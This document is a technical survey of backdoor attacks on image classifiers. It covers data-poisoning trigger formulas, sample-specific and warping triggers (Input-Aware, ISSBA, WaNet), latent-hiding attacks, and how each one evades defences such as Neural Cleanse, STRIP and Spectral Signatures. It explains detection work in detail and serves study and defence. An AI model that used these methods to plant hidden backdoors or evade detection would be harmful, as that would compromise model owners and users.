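# Sample-specific and feature-space triggers in neural network backdoor attacks

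## What is a backdoor trigger, and how can it differ from a fixed patch?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker places in a neural network and that appears only when an input carries a trigger. On all other inputs, the network behaves as its user expects. The trigger is a change to the input, or a property of it, that the attacker chose in advance. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker usually wants every picture with the trigger to receive one chosen label, called the target class. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard illustration in *BadNets*. They stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and their backdoored network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

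The Post-it note is close to the simplest kind of trigger, a patch trigger, which is a small fixed pattern that the attacker pastes at the same place on every input. Later attacks use triggers that differ from image to image, or replace the pattern with a change to the image itself, such as a slight bend or a different style.

### Training on poisoned data

A classifier learns from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels, summed over the whole training set. An attacker who slips altered examples into that set adds terms to the sum. Write T(x) for picture x with the trigger applied, and t for the target class. The network then minimises

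loss on the clean pairs (x, y) + loss on the poisoned pairs (T(x), t),

which is how Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, set the problem out. The training procedure does not distinguish the two parts. The poisoned pictures may show cats, ships and trucks, all labelled t, and the trigger is the one thing they share. Learning that the trigger means t is an easy way to lower the second part of the loss, and it costs almost nothing on the first.

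For a patch, the trigger function is

T(x) = (1 − m)x + mp.

Here p is a pattern of the same size as the picture, and m is a mask, a grid of numbers equal to 1 where the pattern goes and 0 everywhere else. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel, so a pixel under a 0 keeps its old value and a pixel under a 1 takes the pattern's value. For example, a picture could be a single row of four pixels with brightness values 10, 20, 40 and 80. If the mask is 1 only on the last pixel and the pattern's value there is 255 (white), the triggered row is 10, 20, 40, 255. The same mask and pattern change a row of 50, 50, 50, 50 to 50, 50, 50, 255.

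Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small group of them in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the clean images. They added triggered copies with false labels to the training set. With the single-pixel trigger, they tested all 90 pairings of a source digit with a different target digit. Error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for an honestly trained network. The network failed to assign the attacker's label to triggered digits at most 0.09% of the time.

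Their traffic-sign network was a harder case, because signs appear at many sizes and angles. It misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with a picture of a bomb and 93.7% of those with a picture of a flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the three triggers respectively, compared with 90.0% for the network without a backdoor. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell much more than the average, from 88.3% to 76.3%.

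The mask does not have to be all or nothing. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed a whole second image k, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, faintly into the first:

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αk.

This attack, now known as Blend, is the patch formula with m set to the same small number α at every pixel. The attacker can use a low α in the training pictures, which a person might inspect, and a higher α when using the backdoor. Chen and colleagues combined this with a mask in the shape of sunglasses. They blended the glasses into training photographs at α = 0.2 and used them at full strength at test time, as if the attacker had put them on. With 57 such photographs in a training set of around 600,000, the network classified more than 90% of the test faces with glasses as the target person.

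### Measuring the result

Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. Benign accuracy (BA) is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

The words "from other classes" matter because a network with no backdoor can also assign target-class pictures to the target class, simply by recognising them. Guo and colleagues leave those pictures out of the triggered test set, but the formula in the survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, does not exclude them. Under that formula, a network with no backdoor that classified every picture correctly would score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes.

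In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) ran BadNets and Blend under the same protocol on ResNet18, a common image network, at two poisoning rates. Their four datasets range from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), which contain small photographs, to Imagenette, which contains larger ones. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Dataset | BadNets, 5% poisoned | BadNets, 0.3% | Blend, 5% | Blend, 0.3% |
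|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 88.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.97 | 94.04 | 99.38 | 84.22 |
| Imagenette | 100 | 86.7 | 98.9 | 73.5 |

On CIFAR-10, 0.3% is 150 of the 50,000 training pictures. In all sixteen cases, benign accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's, so an owner who checks only that the model works would not notice the backdoor. The attacks' success rates differ more at the low poisoning rate. At 5%, almost any trigger succeeds, so we learn little from a new trigger that scores 99% there.

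Chen and colleagues also checked how often a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, activates the backdoor. This check matters more for an attack meant to give each image its own trigger than for a patch attack.

### Labels, and what the attacker controls

The attacks described so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned samples are falsely given the target label. A person inspecting the data could find a stop sign labeled as a speed limit sign. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. The simplest way to do this is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. But the network can then classify those images by their ordinary content, so learning the trigger does much less to reduce the training loss. The attacker also has fewer images to poison. In a dataset with 100 equally sized classes, the poisoning rate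 cannot exceed 1%.

Attacks also differ in how much access they assume. In the data-poisoning setting, the attacker can only alter some of the training data. Chen and colleagues assumed a particularly weak attacker, who knows neither the network's architecture nor the rest of the training set, so one dishonest member of a data-collection team could carry out the attack. In the supply-chain setting, the attacker trains or edits the model and hands it to the victim. Gu and colleagues described users who pay someone else to train a network and users who download a trained network and adapt it to a new task. They tested the second case by retraining the last layers of a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network that started without the backdoor, so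 much of the backdoor's effect had survived.

The same attack can fall under either heading. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists BadNets as data poisoning because poisoned samples are enough to plant it. But Gu and colleagues let their attacker control the whole training procedure, and in some of the digit runs they had to change the learning step or the batch size to get training to converge. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attacker who fits neither heading well, because they tamper with the code that computes the loss but never see the data or the resulting model.

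Comparisons between attacks need to account for the attacker's access, because a supply-chain attacker can add objectives to the training loss and someone who only contributes images cannot. Access also affects the victim's options, since a company that received a finished model can't search the training data for poisoned images as it could if it had trained the model itself.

### Three questions about a trigger

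Papers on triggers other than fixed patches describe them as dynamic, sample-specific, input-aware, invisible or feature-space. These terms concern three separate questions: whether the pixel change depends on the input, whether the trigger is a pattern or a property, and whether the attack hides the features of triggered inputs.

**Does the pixel change depend on the input?** A trigger can apply a fixed rule whose effect depends on the image. For example, a rule could replace each pixel with the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, dropping the last pixel, which has no neighbour. On a real photograph, this would amount to a slight sideways blur. The rule turns the earlier row 10, 20, 40, 80 into 15, 30, 60, changing the three pixels by 5, 10 and 20. It leaves the values in a flat row of 50s unchanged, whereas the patch wrote the same 255 on both rows.

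A trigger counts as fixed if one pattern, pasted, mixed in or added, could account for its effect on every input. The averaging rule fails this test because it changed the third pixel from 40 to 60 in one image but left it at 50 in another, so the darker pixel became the lighter one. Pasting, mixing in or adding a fixed value never reverses the order of two values in this way. Subtracting the original image from the triggered one is a less reliable test, because the difference can vary even for a patch. A patch writes the same values into every image, so the size of the change depends on the original pixels. The patch above raised the last pixel by 175 in the first row and by 205 in the flat one.

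Published definitions are stricter or looser than this. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the ISSBA attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*. They call an attack sample-specific only if any two different inputs receive different triggers. Blend does not qualify because it always uses the same k. If the trigger is defined as the pixel change, the averaging rule does not qualify either, because it leaves both a flat row of 50s and a flat row of 90s unchanged. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, gives a still stronger condition, that a trigger made for one picture must not work on another. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train their model to satisfy that condition. A fixed rule with a varying effect does not automatically meet it.

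A patch is a fixed pattern that exists apart from any picture, but a trigger can also be a property of how a picture looks, such as a painting style, a warp or a colour cast. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) calls an attack input-space when the trigger is a static change to the pixels, and feature-space when it is a feature of the input, such as an image style.

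At the far end of this range, the attacker uses the backdoor without modifying the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe semantic triggers, which are features that some ordinary inputs already have, such as a car of a rare colour or a certain name in a film review. An input either has such a feature or lacks it, so there is no T to apply at test time. Gu and colleagues had already defined a trigger as any secret property of the input that the attacker chooses, although they tested only patches.

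A trigger can be a pattern that changes with the input. For example, Nguyen and Tran's Input-Aware attack generates a different pattern for each image.

**Does the attack hide the features of triggered inputs?** Features are the activations inside a network, usually taken from the layer before the output. A backdoored network often gives triggered inputs features that form a separate group, which a defender can find. To prevent this, an attacker who controls training can add a penalty that pulls the features of triggered inputs towards those of clean ones. An attacker who controls only the data can do something similar through the choice of samples. Adap-Blend does this with an ordinary blended image as the underlying trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) describes it as leaving the correct label on some triggered pictures, varying the trigger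 during training, and using a stronger version at test time.

### One name for different things

"Feature-space attack" can therefore have three meanings. Wang and colleagues use it to describe the trigger. Xu and Koffas use it in an unrelated sense, for attacks that disguise the network's features, which includes Adap-Blend but not Input-Aware. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an attack in which the difference between T(x) and x varies with x. If "difference" means plain subtraction, even the patch qualifies, and the paper counts existing pixel-space attacks as instances.

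Warping is the clearest example of this confusion. WaNet, introduced by Nguyen and Tran in *WaNet* (2021), bends every picture with one fixed warping field. Wang and colleagues class it as feature-space. So do Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, who name only Input-Aware and ISSBA as sample-specific. Wu and colleagues class WaNet as sample-specific, while Xu and Koffas, and Tajalli and colleagues, put it among the input-space attacks. They classify it differently because they are answering different questions about it, not because any of them has misread it. But a reader who sees that a defence "handles feature-space attacks" cannot tell whether it was tested on warped pictures or disguised features, and success against one is weak evidence of success against the other.

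In this report, a *sample-specific trigger* changes pixels in a way that depends on the input and that no single fixed pattern can reproduce. Either a fixed rule or a trained generator can produce the change. A *feature-space trigger* is defined by a property such as style, warping or colour, with no fixed pixel pattern. *Latent hiding* means making the model's internal representations of triggered inputs hard to separate from those of clean inputs. By these definitions, WaNet's trigger is both sample-specific and feature-space, and the attack does not use latent hiding.

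| Attack | Sample-specific trigger? | Pattern or property? | Latent hiding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | No | Pattern | No |
| Blend | No | Pattern | No |
| Input-Aware | Yes, and not reusable | Pattern | No |
| WaNet | Yes, from one fixed rule | Property | No |
| Adap-Blend | No, variants of one pattern | Pattern | Yes |

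## Why are fixed patch triggers detectable?

A patch trigger is the same on every poisoned picture, so a defender can look for a repeated pattern. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, called such triggers static and pointed out that the attack works less well when the trigger at test time does not match the one in the training pictures.

Five defences from 2018 and 2019 exploit other consequences of the same regularity. They worked well against patches in their original experiments, but attackers have since bypassed all of them. Researchers still use most of them as baselines, for example in *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) and *Temporal Poisoning* (2026).

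The five defenses require access to different things. Neural Cleanse needs the trained model and some clean images. STRIP and SentiNet examine inputs as they reach a deployed model. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need the training set, including the poisoned samples, so *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) rules them out in the supply-chain setting.

### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern that works on everything

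In a network without a backdoor, a single pattern must change images a lot to make pictures of trucks, ships and dogs all be classified as cats. If the network has learned to classify any image with a white 4 × 4 square as a cat, changing 16 pixels is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao et al., 2019) introduced a test for backdoors based on this difference.

The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, so the method tries every class in turn. For a class t, it searches for the mask m and the pattern p that minimise

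loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures x. Here f is the network and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term falls as more of the altered pictures end up in class t, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. The number λ sets the balance, and the procedure adjusts it during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. The expression inside f is the attacker's own patch formula. The attacker chose m and p and then trained the network, whereas the defender leaves the network alone and trains m and p.

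The search produces one mask size per class, and the last step is to check whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the sizes 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 10. Multiplying this deviation by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The class with size 20 is 77.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 77.5 / (1.4826 × 10) = 5.2. Neural Cleanse flags any class on the small side with an index above 2, so it reports this one as the target of a backdoor.

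If no small pattern worked for that class either, the 20 might instead be 90. The median would stay at 97.5, and the median absolute deviation would drop to 7.5. The most extreme sizes would be 80 and 115, each with an index of 17.5 / (1.4826 × 7.5) = 1.6. No class would exceed 2, so the model would pass.

Wang and colleagues ran the test on six backdoored networks. They trained four of them, using a white square covering about 1% of the picture as the trigger, and took the other two, both face-recognition networks, from an earlier attack. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for the clean version of each. In the digit network, the attacker's square had 16 pixels, and the recovered mask added up to 12 and lay in the same corner. In one of the two networks from the earlier attack, the search found a different trigger that also worked. Its mask added up to 311, compared with 3,481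 for the attacker's, and lay in a different part of the picture.

In a face network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the target but also wrongly flagged 23 other classes. That count is not surprising, because about 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations below the centre, which would be 29 classes out of 1,283. However, the method flagged no classes in the clean version of that network. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also found that the threshold of 2 sometimes gives very high false positive rates.

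The method assumes that one pattern works on all inputs and that this pattern is small compared with the patterns the other classes need. Wang and colleagues found that the second assumption can fail. On 32 × 32 traffic signs, a white square larger than 14 × 14 no longer stood out, and neither did the infected classes when more than 8 of the 43 had their own triggers. In the second case, the search still recovered the right patterns, but so many masks were small that none was an outlier.

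A fixed trigger can also be faint and cover the whole image, so an attacker can evade Neural Cleanse without sample-specific triggers. Neural Cleanse penalises the area of the mask, which makes it poor at finding such patterns. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes one that does not depend on the data, and its Neural Cleanse index was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on a dataset with 100 classes.

With a sample-specific trigger, the first assumption fails as well, because no single choice of m and p reproduces what the attacker does to every picture. The search still returns a pattern, since a pattern with enough pixels can push any input into any class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered "trigger" for the aeroplane class that looks like an aeroplane. The target class can then have an ordinary mask size, like the 90 in the example. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) reports an index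 below 2 on all three of its datasets and gives this explanation.

### STRIP: a prediction that survives blending

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests inputs instead of models. The defender makes 100 copies of each incoming picture and blends each copy with a different clean picture. Blending a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 or a 0 changes what the network sees, so its predictions vary. If the 8 carries a trigger, it remains in every blend, and the network keeps predicting the target class.

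The score is an entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i on blend n. A prediction of 99% for one class and 1% for another contributes 0.08 bits, and an even split between two classes contributes 1 bit. The defender measures H on clean pictures beforehand and chooses a cut-off that would reject, say, 1% of them.

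The formula does not quite match the verbal description. It averages the uncertainty within each prediction, so a network that confidently predicted a different class for every blend would also score near zero. This did no harm in the experiments, presumably because blending two images usually produces uncertain predictions.

STRIP missed none of the 2,000 triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with cut-offs that rejected between 0.5% and 2% of clean pictures. On handwritten digits with a square trigger, a cut-off that rejected 1% of clean digits let through 1.85% of triggered ones. STRIP can also detect large triggers. When Gao and colleagues spread a Hello Kitty image over the entire picture at 70% transparency, the entropies of clean and triggered inputs did not overlap. However, the gap between the lowest clean value, 0.0035, and the highest triggered value, 0.0024, was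 narrow.

STRIP therefore depends on the trigger still deciding the prediction after its image is blended with another. Gao and colleagues restricted their claims to triggers that work on any input. They also tested a patch that worked on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Clean and triggered inputs still had different entropy distributions, but a defender would have needed examples of triggered inputs to use the difference. They thought an attacker targeting a single input might prefer an adversarial example, a small change that fools an ordinary network, because it requires no tampering with the model. Nguyen and Tran later built a backdoor with triggers made for individual inputs.

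### SentiNet: a small region that decides the answer

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) assumes the "localized universal attacks" named in its title, in which the malicious part of a picture occupies a small connected area (localized) and works on many different pictures (universal).

SentiNet starts with Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to a prediction, and keeps the parts above 15% of the map's maximum. Since the map may also cover ordinary content, such as the face next to a sticker, SentiNet subtracts regions that support other likely classes. It then cuts out what is left and pastes it onto clean test pictures. A trigger will make the model classify most of them as the target class, which an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear should not do.

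A large region could change predictions just by covering the object underneath. To control for this, SentiNet pastes random noise of the same shape onto the same pictures and records how confident the network remains. A region is suspicious if its content changes many predictions while noise in its place leaves the network confident. The defender draws the boundary between normal and suspicious regions using only clean pictures.

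On a backdoored face-recognition network, SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attack pictures and wrongly flagged one of 400 clean ones. It was less accurate on Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, where the trigger was a yellow flower, detecting 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagging 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to that network's coarser heatmaps, which tended to include surroundings along with the flower.

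They also showed that an attacker who is allowed to alter the whole picture can make the heatmap point anywhere, but they set this case aside because their threat model covered only local changes. A style filter or a warp alters the whole picture, so there may be no compact region to cut out, even if the attacker doesn't try to mislead the heatmap. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, the backdoored model's heatmaps looked the same as those of a clean model.

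### Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures: a second group inside a class

The remaining two defences use the network's features to look for poisoned samples in the training set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) argues that the network gives genuine and poisoned samples the target label for different reasons. If the target label is 7, a genuine 7 gets it for having the shape of a 7, while a poisoned 6 gets it for having the shape of a 6 together with the trigger. The features of the two samples should therefore differ.

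The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects the last hidden layer's activations for every training sample. For each label, the method compresses the activations to ten dimensions and splits them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Because k-means returns two clusters even when no samples are poisoned, the defender needs a second test. The defender can compare the clusters' sizes. With 15% of a digit's samples poisoned, the split was 15 to 85, while clean classes mostly split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without one cluster and see how it classifies that cluster's samples. The retrained network classifies poisoned images of a 6 as 6s, rather than as the label the attacker gave them.

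With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%, so the separation came from what the network had learned.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the same second group without clustering. For each label, they subtract the average feature vector from every sample's features and find the direction v along which the results vary most. A large enough group of outliers will itself cause much of the variation, so v tends to point towards it. The outlier score of a sample is

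((features of the sample − average features) · v)²

and the defender removes the samples with the highest scores, then retrains. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned samples that the defender expects.

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the features in any direction within the clean group and within the poisoned group. The method separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. With 10% poison, the condition requires the averages to be 7.7σ apart. With 3%, it requires 14σ. A CIFAR-10 attack that poisons 0.3% of the whole training set poisons roughly 3% of the target class. Although the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten the constant, it shows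 why sparse poison is harder to find.

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" reports tests of single-pixel, X-shaped and L-shaped triggers on CIFAR-10, with the number of poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. In most runs, at most ten poisoned images survived the removal step. In the worst run, 57 of 250 survived, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

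Both methods assume that the features of poisoned samples form a separate group. This separation has been observed in trained networks, but it doesn't always occur, even with fixed triggers. Guo and colleagues note that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can leave poisoned and clean samples poorly separated, although Tran and colleagues had success with such triggers. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), whose poisoned pictures show no visible trigger, Spectral Signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures for most pairs of classes, even when given the class to search.

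Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around their defence, but Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) described one in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*. They first confirmed that latent separation appears across a diverse set of existing attacks, then built Adap-Blend and similar attacks to suppress it.

### Which assumptions break by definition?

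Abbasi and colleagues conclude from later results that many classical defences work against reusable patches but struggle with input-aware and sample-specific triggers. Some of this difficulty follows directly from the nature of the triggers, and the rest depends on how the particular attack and network behave.

| Assumption | Defences that rely on it | Does a sample-specific trigger break it by definition? | Does a feature-space trigger break it by definition? |
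|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses the same pattern on all inputs | Neural Cleanse, SentiNet | Yes | Yes |
| The trigger covers a small area | Neural Cleanse, SentiNet | No | No, though styles and warps usually do |
| The trigger survives blending | STRIP | No | No |
| Triggered inputs have separate features | Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures | No | No |

Li and colleagues, who introduced the ISSBA attack, argued that Neural Cleanse, heatmap methods, STRIP and even pruning, which removes suspicious neurons, assume the same trigger for every sample. This is right for the first two. STRIP is a less clear case, because it doesn't move the trigger to another picture but blends the whole triggered picture, at reduced strength, with others. The network may or may not still recognise a warp in the blend. The Input-Aware attack is more likely to escape, since Nguyen and Tran train the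 network to ignore a trigger that does not belong to the picture, and blending changes the picture. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* reports that triggered inputs had the same high entropy as clean ones, but this is evidence about that attack, not about sample-specific triggers in general.

A defence can also succeed despite a "yes" in the table. Neural Cleanse can find a shortcut that the attacker never intended, as it did in the face network. Experiments on WaNet's warping have given conflicting results. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) recovered small triggers for both clean and backdoored pairs of classes, so the backdoored pairs did not stand out. In *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which tests a model that matches pictures with text, the mask for the target class had a size of about 4,900 with WaNet, compared with 570 with Blend and 9,900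 in a clean model. The warp seems to have left a trace that a search for fixed patterns could pick up, but a much weaker one than Blend left. Wang, Mei and colleagues responded to the mismatch by moving the search into feature space.

Chen and colleagues attributed the separation between poisoned and clean features to the false label. When a poisoned 6 is labelled as a 7, the network still detects the features of a 6, because it has to distinguish 6s from 7s. This explanation doesn't require the trigger to be the same on every 6. A dirty-label attack with a different trigger for each picture can therefore leave just as clear a second group, unless the attacker also takes steps to hide it.

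## How can every input get its own trigger?

In a patch attack, the mask m and the pattern p are constants. To give each picture its own trigger, the attacker replaces them with a function, usually a second neural network, that takes a picture and returns a change to that picture. The poisoned pictures no longer share an obvious pattern, so the classifier must learn some other feature that marks them, which the attacker does not directly choose. The classifier may learn to check whether a trigger was made for the picture it appears in. It may also learn some quirk that the function leaves on every picture. In that case, the triggers differ in their pixels but work like a single trigger.

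Three early attacks, Input-Aware, ISSBA and LIRA, differ mainly in how they deal with this.

### Input-Aware: a generator trained with the classifier

Nguyen and Tran assume a supply-chain attacker, who trains a classifier f and a generator g at the same time. The generator turns a picture x into a pattern g(x), and the patch formula puts the pattern on the picture:

T(x) = (1 − m)x + m·g(x).

The mask m also depends on the picture. It comes from a separate network, which Nguyen and Tran trained first and then froze to keep the main training stable.

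Suppose the attacker asks only for the usual two things, correct labels on clean pictures and the target class t on triggered ones. Nothing in that loss rewards variety. A classifier learns a constant pattern more easily than a changing one, so the generator drifts towards a single pattern for all pictures, and the attack turns back into a patch attack. Nguyen and Tran therefore add a diversity loss, computed on pairs of different pictures x and x′:

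||x − x′|| / ||g(x) − g(x′)||.

The double bars stand for distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. If two pictures are 10 apart and their patterns are 5 apart, the loss is 2. If the patterns are 0.1 apart, the loss is 100, and it grows without limit as the patterns become identical. Because the numerator is the distance between the pictures, similar pictures can have fairly similar patterns without a large loss.

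The diversity loss acts only on the generator, so it doesn't stop the classifier from accepting any generated pattern on any picture. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran introduced a cross-trigger mode. During training, each picture has a 10% chance of receiving its own trigger and the label t, and a 10% chance of receiving another picture's trigger while keeping its correct label. Otherwise it stays clean. Since pictures in cross-trigger mode also carry generated patterns, the presence of a pattern no longer predicts t, and the classifier has to use the match between pattern and picture.

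Nguyen and Tran removed each part in turn on CIFAR-10:

| Diversity loss | Cross-trigger mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The attack works, and triggers rarely work on other pictures |
| Yes | No | The attack works, but any trigger works on any picture |
| No | Yes | Training fails, with all accuracies at 10% |
| No | No | One pattern for all pictures, as in BadNets |

In the third row, the generator produces the same pattern for every picture, so the classifier trains on the same triggered picture with the label t in one mode and its correct label in the other. This contradiction explains the failure on triggered pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures also stayed at 10%, the level of guessing, so the conflict seems to have disrupted training as a whole.

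In the second row, the patterns still varied from picture to picture, but Neural Cleanse flagged the network with an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold of 2. If any trigger works on any picture, each trigger is a universal pattern, and the defender needs to find only one. Varying the trigger therefore defeats Neural Cleanse only if the classifier also rejects triggers that belong to other pictures.

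The percentages below are the results with both parts in place. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Cross-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of pictures that still receive their correct label when they carry another picture's trigger. It should be compared with clean accuracy, because the network also mislabels some pictures that carry no trigger. On CIFAR-10, cross-trigger accuracy was about 6.5 percentage points lower than clean accuracy. Even if all of the extra errors fell in the target class, borrowed triggers would work on only a small minority of pictures. The attacker can also make the matching stricter by training more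 on borrowed triggers. When Nguyen and Tran raised the share of pictures in cross-trigger mode from 2.5% to 50%, cross-trigger accuracy rose from about 80% to 93%.

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports a rerun of the attack with the published code, which gave similar figures for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and extended the test to larger pictures. On a set of 100 faces, cross-trigger accuracy was 82.5%, against a clean accuracy of 89.8%. On 100 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the figures were 81.3% and 83.5%. Attack success was at least 98.5% throughout.

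Neural Cleanse did not detect the full attack on any of Nguyen and Tran's three datasets. Under STRIP, the backdoored model's entropies on triggered pictures covered about the same range as a clean model's. Nguyen and Tran also tried Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures. Clean accuracy was not much higher than attack success at any stage of pruning, so pruning away the backdoor would have ruined the classifier.

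Smoothing the pictures before classification did not disable the trigger either. With a 3 × 3 filter, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 69.30% while attack success stayed at 99.61%. Nguyen and Tran do not report how many smoothed clean pictures were also classified as the target class, so smoothing itself may account for some of that success. They acknowledge as a weakness that the patterns look unnatural to a person.

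### ISSBA: a string hidden in every picture

Li and colleagues designed ISSBA for the data-poisoning setting, in which the attacker cannot add a diversity loss or a cross-trigger mode to the victim's training. The trigger function therefore has to be ready before the classifier exists. ISSBA borrows one from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and returns a picture that looks almost the same. A decoder network tries to read the string back. The attacker trains the two together on clean pictures to minimise

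2.0 × pixel change + 1.5 × perceptual change + 0.5 × critic's score + 1.5 × decoding error.

The pixel change is the squared difference between the original and the encoded picture. The perceptual change compares the features that another network computes for the two pictures, which tracks human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. The critic is a network trained to distinguish encoded pictures from originals. These three terms keep the change inconspicuous, and the remaining term forces it to carry the string.

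The attack needs only the encoder. The attacker runs it on some of the training pictures, gives them the label t and passes the data on. The string is the same for every picture, but the pixel change that encodes it depends on the picture.

Li and colleagues tested this on 200 classes from ImageNet, with 100,000 training images, and on the 100 people with the most photographs in MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset. They poisoned 10% of the training set and trained a ResNet18 on each. Attack success was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on the faces. Benign accuracy was 85.5% on ImageNet and 96.5% on the faces, compared with 85.8% and 97.3% for models trained on clean data. With 2% poisoned, attack success was still above 95% on both.

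Li and colleagues call the trigger invisible based on how the pictures look, although the pixel changes are not especially small. The largest change to a pixel was 83 brightness levels out of 255 on ImageNet and 91 on the faces, compared with 23 for a faintly blended square. They argue that their pictures still look natural, whereas the square shows up on dark backgrounds.

The attack also resisted the defences tested. ISSBA's success rate was still above 95% after Fine-Pruning removed 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, while the rates for BadNets and Blend dropped sharply. Neural Cleanse gave ISSBA a lower anomaly index than the other two attacks, and the patterns it recovered did not resemble the trigger. STRIP's entropies were higher for ISSBA, and SentiNet's heatmaps did not highlight a trigger region.

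Their test of Spectral Signatures is harder to interpret, because the high poisoning rate may explain the result better than the sample-specific trigger does. Clean samples received unexpectedly high outlier scores, which Li and colleagues count as a success for the attack. But Spectral Signatures relies on poisoned samples being the minority within their class, and poisoning 10% of 100,000 pictures puts 10,000 poisoned pictures into a class with at most 500 genuine ones. When poisoned pictures make up about 95% of the class, the genuine ones are the outliers, whatever the trigger looks like. This poisoning rate would also leave one class about 20 times as large as the others, which an owner could notice by counting labels.

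Li and colleagues then tested whether one picture's trigger works on another. They took the pixel change the encoder had made to one test picture and added it to a different one. Attack success fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but was still 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that faces are similar enough for one face's trigger to work on another. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* describes ISSBA's triggers as non-reusable, which this test contradicts for faces and only partly supports for ImageNet.

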